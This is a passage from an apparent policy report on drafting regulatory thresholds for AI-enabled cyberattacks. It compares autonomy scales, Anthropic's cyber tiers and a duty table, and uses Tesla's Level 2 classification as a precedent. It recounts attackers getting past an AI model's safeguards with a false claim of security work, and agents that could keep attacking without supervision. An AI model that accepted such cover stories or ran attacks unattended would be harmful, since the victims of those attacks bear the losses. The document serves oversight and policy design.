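2. Estimate the number of attacks with the model. Suppose that only ten attackers manage to use it. At half an hour per target, they attack 20,000 targets. The other 190 attackers still attack 1,900.
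3. Estimate the number of breaches. Suppose that the agents succeed only half as often as people, at 5%. They cause 1,000 breaches, and the other attackers cause 190.
4. Subtract the original harm. The total of 1,190 breaches is 990 more than before, so the model adds $990 million.
5. Allow for doubt about the model. If experts see a 30% chance that it can really do this, the expected added harm is 0.3 × $990 million = $297 million, which is below the $500 million threshold.
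6. Update on a test. Suppose that the model does well on a help-budget test, and that 90% of capable models would do so but only 20% of others. The chance that the model is capable rises to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 66%. The expected added harm rises to about $652 million, and the model crosses the threshold.

Steps 5 and 6 form a very small Bayesian network, with one arrow from the model's ability to its test result. A realistic network would also treat the number of attackers, their success rate and the losses as uncertain.

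The answer is sensitive to the guesses behind it. If the agents succeed 1% of the time instead of 5%, the expected added harm after the test falls to about $125 million. A developer that wanted to avoid the threshold could assume the lower rate, so it should have to publish its assumptions and show which of them would change whether the threshold is met.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that experts often disagree, and that companies selling security products may exaggerate some threats. Someone also has to keep revising both the network's structure and its numbers. Even with a perfect estimate, society would still have to decide how much harm is too much.

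### Objections to the drafts

#### Ordinary tools already save labour

A vulnerability scanner, which checks systems for known flaws, can do in an hour work that would take a person ten hours. If that time saving is enough to cross a threshold, the threshold covers software that security teams have used for decades.

Measuring the whole attack solves most of this problem. In the 100-hour example, a scanner that makes the survey stage ten times faster saves 18 hours. The attack still takes 82 hours, so it is about 1.2 times faster overall.

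The comparison also needs a fixed date. If three successive models each cut the remaining labour by a factor of three, together they cut it 27-fold, but none achieves a tenfold saving over the one before. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Google DeepMind now compares models with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

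A fixed baseline becomes harder to measure as it ages. In a few years, skilled testers who are used to working without AI may be hard to find, and the old tools may not work on new systems. Assessors should time people on the reference attacks soon and keep the results. When an attack becomes obsolete, they can replace it with one of similar difficulty, much as statisticians replace goods in a price index. For new kinds of attack, nobody will have measured the baseline labour, so assessors will have to estimate it.

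#### Weak models may cross early

A fairly weak model might cut the labour needed to attack badly defended websites by a factor of ten. If every such model triggered the strictest safeguards, a company would spread its effort thinly across many models or start to treat the threshold as a formality.

The rule can prevent this by setting a minimum level of defence for the targets, as the stage draft does, and by attaching lighter duties to a lower threshold. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier response but objects that the framework does not explain what separates significant from severe harm for chemical, biological and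 similar weapons.

The new levels do not cover cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind already has an alert threshold for those. Gemini 3 Pro reached it without reaching the critical level, and the company kept its protections in place as a precaution. A lower threshold can therefore lead to useful action without triggering the strictest response. These changes answer most of the objection. It still applies to models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot reliably add safeguards after release, so even the lighter duties have to apply before release.

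#### Security testing looks the same

Companies pay testers to break into their systems and report the flaws. A model that lets a criminal attack 16 companies a day may also let a tester check 16 a day, going through the same stages and saving as much labour.

A capability trigger should make no exception for testers, because what the model can do does not depend on who uses it. Developers should put the exception in the safeguards instead. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons, for instance, let trusted users bypass some filters, and a developer could do the same for verified security testers. A conduct trigger should cover only attacks that the target system's owner did not authorise.

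GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for security firms. A developer often cannot check such a claim without contacting the supposed client, and strict checks would exclude some honest testers, especially those who work alone.

The result draft is also unclear about how to treat benefits to defenders. Google DeepMind recommended only moderate security for models that crossed its 2025 cost thresholds, partly because AI might improve defence as well. A developer could similarly argue that its model prevents more harm than it causes. In the sample wording, "add" could refer to attackers' gains alone or to the balance after subtracting defenders' gains, and a drafter should decide which. Counting only attackers' gains is safer when deciding whether to add safeguards, because the defenders who benefit are often not the organisations that criminals attack. The balance matters more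 when deciding whether to release the model at all.

#### Results appear only after harm

A rule triggered by $500 million in losses takes effect only after victims have suffered them. The words "or expects" allow a developer to act earlier, but an optimistic developer may not expect the losses and so may not act before they occur.

A better solution is to use the labour draft as an early trigger. If tests show that a model cuts the labour needed tenfold, the developer must add safeguards before release and publish an estimate of the harm. If the estimate or later losses reach the result threshold, stricter duties apply. The result draft can therefore also cover a model that scored low in laboratory tests but proved dangerous once operators learned to work with it.

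The need to show what caused the harm remains the weakest part of the result draft. Losses may rise because there are more criminals, companies have bought insecure software, or victims report more attacks. Campaigns often use several models, so each developer can blame another's. The word "plausible" helps by setting a low standard of proof, which is appropriate when the consequence is an extra safeguard or a report. A law that imposed fines for the harm itself would need stronger evidence, which may not exist for a campaign that used several companies' models.

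## Writing graded autonomy levels

Under each of the partial-automation drafts, a model still either crosses the threshold or doesn't. Graded autonomy levels replace the threshold with an ordered scale, from a human doing everything to AI doing everything, with different duties at different levels. An operator's approvals may then move a campaign down a level, but the rule still covers it.

### Four scales

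#### Ten levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up ten levels of automation for controlling undersea machines from a distance. In the version that later researchers usually quote, the computer does the following:

1. Offers no help, so the human decides and does everything.
2. Lists all the options.
3. Narrows the options to a few.
4. Recommends one.
5. Carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
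6. Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. Acts, then always informs the human.
8. Acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. Decides and does everything, ignoring the human.

The step from Level 5 to Level 6 matters most for runaway attacks. At Level 5, the system waits for a human to approve its requests, while at Level 6 it proceeds unless a human objects. Campaign B is at Level 5 because its agents wait for an answer. If its software treated unanswered requests as approved, the campaign would be at Level 6 and could continue after the operator's arrest.

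In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by giving a system separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Separate levels suit campaigns like GTG-20006's, in which people chose every target but some data collection ran unattended.

#### Driving levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person is driving and must watch the road throughout, even though a Level 2 car can steer and control its speed. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over within its conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 therefore depends on whether a person has to watch the road, not on how well the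 car drives.

#### Cybersecurity levels

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapted the driving levels to tools that test computer systems for weaknesses.

| Level | What the tools or AI do | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Everything, without tools, which is virtually impossible |
| 1 | Carry out commands | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Suggest plans and write code | Carries out every action |
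| 3 | Plan, scan and exploit in well-defined situations | Handles unusual cases, checks findings and deals with fixes |
| 4 | Cover the whole assessment, including fixes | Oversees, intervening as little as possible |
| 5 | Everything, in all conditions | Nothing |

In mid-2025, Mayoral-Vilches placed the most advanced tools at Levels 3 and 4. One was XBOW, whose makers called it fully autonomous and said it needed no human input. It had topped the rankings on HackerOne, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws, but XBOW's own security team had reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches works on a competing tool, CAI, which he also calls semi-autonomous.

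#### User roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
- Level 2, collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
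- Level 5, observer: the agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off.

Feng and colleagues' "operator" does most of the work by hand, whereas the operator of a campaign directs agents. "Consultant" can cause similar confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists these roles alongside an older scale by Morris and colleagues, in which Level 2 is "AI as a consultant". The AI gives the advice at that level, but the user gives it at Feng and colleagues' Level 3. A rule should therefore define each level in full and not rely on its name or number.

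### Placing five campaigns

Besides the three invented campaigns, the table includes two real ones, GTG-1002's espionage campaign and an extortion campaign from early 2025. In the extortion campaign, which Jackson and colleagues summarise from Anthropic's reports, a criminal with limited technical skills used a coding agent against 17 organisations in a month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000.

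| Campaign | Cybersecurity level | User-role level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4, or 5 if the agents could do the same in all conditions | 5, or 4 if the agents could ask for help |
| B | 3 or 4 | 4, or 3 if the operator's advice shaped the plans |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| GTG-1002 | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Extortion of 17 organisations | 3 or 4 | From 2 to 5, depending on the description |

The extortion case is hard to place because Jackson and colleagues describe the criminal's role in two ways. They first write that the criminal gave the agent some preferences and a cover story and then "watched" it work, which sounds like an observer. They then contrast the case with GTG-1002 because humans had remained heavily involved in directing the extortion, which sounds more like a collaborator. An assessor would need the recording sheet to choose between the two roles.

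B's cybersecurity level is uncertain for a different reason. Mayoral-Vilches allows human oversight at Level 4, and CAI, which aims for that level, has a human supervisor. But he also writes that a system that requires human clicks can reach Level 3 at most. A later paper, *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), groups the levels into three overlapping ways of working. It puts Level 4 both in the group where a human makes the final decision and in the group where a human only oversees. An assessor needs to separate these two roles to rate B, so the paper doesn't settle B's level.

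#### Where the scales disagree

Levels on the cybersecurity scale rise mainly as AI takes on more tasks, while levels on the user-role scale rise as the user does less. A weak agent that attacks badly defended websites without supervision can therefore reach the top of the user-role scale. It could not reach Level 5 on the cybersecurity scale, because that level requires success in all conditions, which no single campaign can prove.

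Feng and colleagues deliberately treat autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action. Their scale therefore suits a conduct trigger, but it could badly understate the danger if used for a capability trigger, because an attacker can remove the requirement to consult the user.

The cybersecurity scale also needs a change before anyone uses it to grade attacks. Level 4 adds the task of fixing the flaws, which criminals have no reason to do. The placements above replace that task with the affect stage, which includes actions such as stealing data.

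Some writers define autonomy by how a system makes decisions. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) uses the word only for independent decisions in unpredictable environments and calls the execution of predefined rules automation. By that definition, a fixed program that attacks thousands of websites with nobody present is automated, not autonomous. A rule meant to cover such programs should be based on who had to take part, regardless of what the system is called.

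### Anthropic's two cyber tiers

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes the framework's two tiers for cyber offence:

- Tier 1: the model gives meaningful technical help with active operations that use known methods. Some of the work is automated, but the model still depends on human input to complete large-scale operations.
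- Tier 2: the model can conduct operations "completely and autonomously", with "novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence".

Tier 2 thus combines the extent of automation with novelty and persistence, which leaves a gap between Tier 1 and Tier 2. Suppose that campaign A used only known methods. Its model was beyond Tier 1 because it did not depend on human input, but it had not reached Tier 2 because it had shown nothing novel. Campaign B's model fits Tier 1 if it needed the operator's input, but falls into the same gap if it needed only permission.

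Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. It wrote that the model was completing more tasks autonomously and approaching Tier 2, but had not yet shown novel offensive capability. In one test, the model produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, starting from known crashes in Firefox with some of its protections removed. In another, it looked for flaws in fully patched open-source software and achieved the highest grade of exploit on 17 targets. "Novel" must therefore mean more than writing a new exploit, and the model's tier depends heavily on how much more is required.

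Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again found no sign of novel offensive capabilities, although the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every reported cyber test.

The gap between the tiers has had limited practical effect so far, because Anthropic added protections before Tier 2 required them. It judged Mythos 5.1 strong enough that the public version needed additional blocks on harmful cyber uses. Still, a framework written to satisfy the law should not depend on a company choosing to do more than the tier requires. Anthropic could close the gap by grading automation, novelty and persistence separately, or by adding a tier for models that carry out complete attacks with known methods.

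### The same level at a hundred times the size

Most scales attach stricter duties to higher autonomy levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to rate their own agents, adopts the five user roles and calls for more rigorous controls as autonomy rises. This works for a company's own agents, where a person's involvement usually makes mistakes less likely, but less well for attacks, because an autonomy level does not show how much one person can do.

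If campaign B's operator approves all 100 targets in one batch at each checkpoint, output per operator hour can rise from 2 targets to 200. The operator is an approver in both versions, and the agents do the same tasks, so the two versions get the same rating on both scales.

Feng and colleagues identify a related problem in company safety frameworks. Suppose a Level 5 agent can earn money on its own, while a Level 4 agent fails alone but succeeds once a user gives a simple approval. A framework that tests only whether agents succeed without help would rate the Level 4 agent as safer, although the two pose similar risks in practice.

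### A two-way table

A rule can deal with size by grading output per operator hour separately from autonomy. The following draft reduces autonomy to three rows.

| | Under 0.1 targets per operator hour | 0.1 to 10 targets per operator hour | Over 10 targets per operator hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **People carry out the attack, with AI help** | Enforce the usage policy | Add safeguards against misuse before release | Check whether ordinary tools explain the output; if not, add the strictest safeguards against misuse before release |
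| **Agents carry out the attack but stop if nobody answers** | Enforce the usage policy; test each new version with human help | Add safeguards against misuse before release; report campaigns of this kind | Have the strictest safeguards against misuse in place during development; report campaigns of this kind |
| **Agents carry out the attack and continue if nobody answers** | Monitor for unattended attacks and be able to cut them off | Add safeguards against misuse and a tested way to cut off attacks before release; report campaigns of this kind | Halt development until the strictest safeguards and a tested cut-off are in place; report campaigns of this kind |

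The columns mainly determine how hard the developer must work to prevent misuse, and the bottom row adds duties to stop an attack that nobody is supervising. The boundary at 0.1 targets an hour matches the tenfold saving in the labour draft, since a skilled person who needs 100 hours per target attacks 0.01 targets an hour, and a tenfold saving raises that to 0.1. The boundary at 10 is a judgement, and at that rate one person can attack 80 targets in an eight-hour day.

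Campaign C belongs in the top left cell, B in the middle cell and A in the bottom right. The batched version of B belongs one column to the right of B, where the duties are nearly as strict as those for A. A developer cannot cut off a model that runs on an attacker's own computers, so it could not meet the bottom row's duties for a model that anyone can download.

The safeguards depend on what the model can do. Before release, the developer would test the model with different amounts of human help and assign it to the strictest cell it reaches. A real campaign can later show that the model belongs in a stricter cell. The duty to report depends on how the campaign was actually run.

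#### Working GTG-1002 through the table

GTG-1002's agents carried out most of the work and waited for approval at critical points, so the campaign belongs in the middle row. Only a test could establish whether the agents could have continued without those approvals. If they could have, the model itself may belong in the bottom row.

The column requires an estimate of hours. Going by Anthropic's two timed examples, a target that went through both reviews took 7 to 30 minutes of the operator's time, or between 2 and 9 targets per operator hour.

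Those figures leave out the time people spent building the software and checking Claude's false findings. If checking took two hours per target and setup took 200 hours, spread over 100 targets as in the labour draft, the total rises to about four and a half hours per target, and output falls to about 0.2 targets per hour. The campaign would still be in the middle cell. It would leave that cell only if people had spent more than ten hours on each target, so we can place it without knowing the exact hours.

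It is less secure if the rule counts breaches. If 5 of the roughly 30 attacks succeeded, the higher estimate of hours gives about 0.04 breaches per hour, which belongs in the left column. The table counts targets because a developer can usually see attempts in its records but often can't tell which succeeded.

Under the middle cell, Anthropic would have reported the campaign and strengthened the safeguards that the operators had evaded. Under a full-autonomy threshold, the human approvals could have been reason enough to end the inquiry.

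The table has more boundaries to argue about than a single threshold does. But neighbouring cells mostly differ by one or two duties, so a small error in the estimate matters less than it would if all the duties began at one threshold.

### How Tesla used Level 2 in California

When heavy duties begin at a certain level, companies have a reason to stay just below it. California defines autonomous technology as technology capable of driving "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) applies its autonomous vehicle rules to Levels 3 to 5. Companies that test such cars on public roads need a permit and must report collisions within ten days. For years, they also had to report annually how often the system disengaged and a person took over.

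In late 2020, Tesla told the DMV that its Full Self-Driving package, including a new feature for city streets, was a Level 2 system, and that it expected the feature to remain Level 2 on its final release. PlainSite, a legal transparency website, published the correspondence in March 2021. Because of this classification, Tesla's customers could use the feature on public roads and Tesla did not have to report their collisions and disengagements under the testing rules, as companies testing Level 4 cars, such as Waymo, did.

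Tesla says its drivers must stay attentive and ready to take over at any moment. This is a serious argument under the SAE standard, which bases a level on how the manufacturer designed the system to be used. Critics answered that Tesla was in effect testing a self-driving system with ordinary customers as its safety drivers. In January 2022, the DMV told Tesla it was reconsidering the classification, citing videos of dangerous driving and federal investigations. The DMV does not appear to have changed the classification.

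The classification also affects permits. In 2025, Tesla began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area with an employee in the driver's seat, under a state permit for chartered cars rather than autonomous vehicles.

Regulators have since dealt with some of the consequences without moving the line between levels. From June 2021, the federal road safety agency required manufacturers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones, though it relaxed the requirements in 2025. A California law in force since 2023 bars manufacturers and dealers from marketing partial automation in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself. In December 2025, the state's DMV found that Tesla's marketing was misleading. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward with a problem, but it changed its marketing. In February 2026, the DMV dropped a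 threatened suspension of Tesla's sales licence.

The federal reporting order is the most useful precedent for AI attacks. It imposed a lighter reporting duty one autonomy level below the heavier duties, so a manufacturer could not avoid all reporting by keeping a human in charge. The two-way table similarly requires reports when agents wait for a person. But lighter duties are harder to justify for a supervised attack than for a supervised car, because a criminal's supervision doesn't protect anyone.

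### Does a level belong to the model, the software or the use?

The same model can answer questions in one program, wait for approval in another and run unattended in a third. A rule that refers to "a Level 4 AI" without specifying which of these uses it covers lets the developer rate the model by the least autonomous one.

Feng and colleagues assign the level to the finished agent, including its model, tools and environment. They propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. They suggest that the outside body could be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company.

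This arrangement makes sense for agents that companies sell to one another, but it offers little protection against criminals who write their own software around a model, as GTG-1002 did. A certificate showing that one product always waits for approval does not limit what the same model can do in other software.

For safeguards on a model, the level should therefore be the highest that the model can reach with software an attacker could readily obtain. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation is one way to find it. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and is at Level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. If it falls short, a helper gives approvals and other basic help at Level 4, then advice at Level 3, and so on. The agent's level is the first at which it passes.

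A model's autonomy level depends on the pass mark. In the help-budget example, models X and Y each solved 20% of the tasks alone, so a pass mark of 20% puts both at Level 5. With a pass mark of 75%, Y needs three short messages of advice, which puts it at about Level 3, while X still fails after five messages. An attacker with many targets may accept a 20% success rate, so a high pass mark can make a dangerous model look dependent on people. The rule should set the pass mark, and assessors should publish the results at each amount of help.

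In incident reports, the level applies to the particular campaign, or to each major task if the human role varied. The developer will usually have to assign the level first because it holds the records. Like Tesla, it has a reason to choose the level with the lighter duties. A regulator should therefore be able to see the evidence and change the level, and an outside tester should be able to repeat the developer's tests. The two-way table also reduces the benefit of a low rating, because a developer that describes unattended agents as supervised avoids the duties in the bottom row but must still provide the misuse safeguards set by the number of targets per operator hour.
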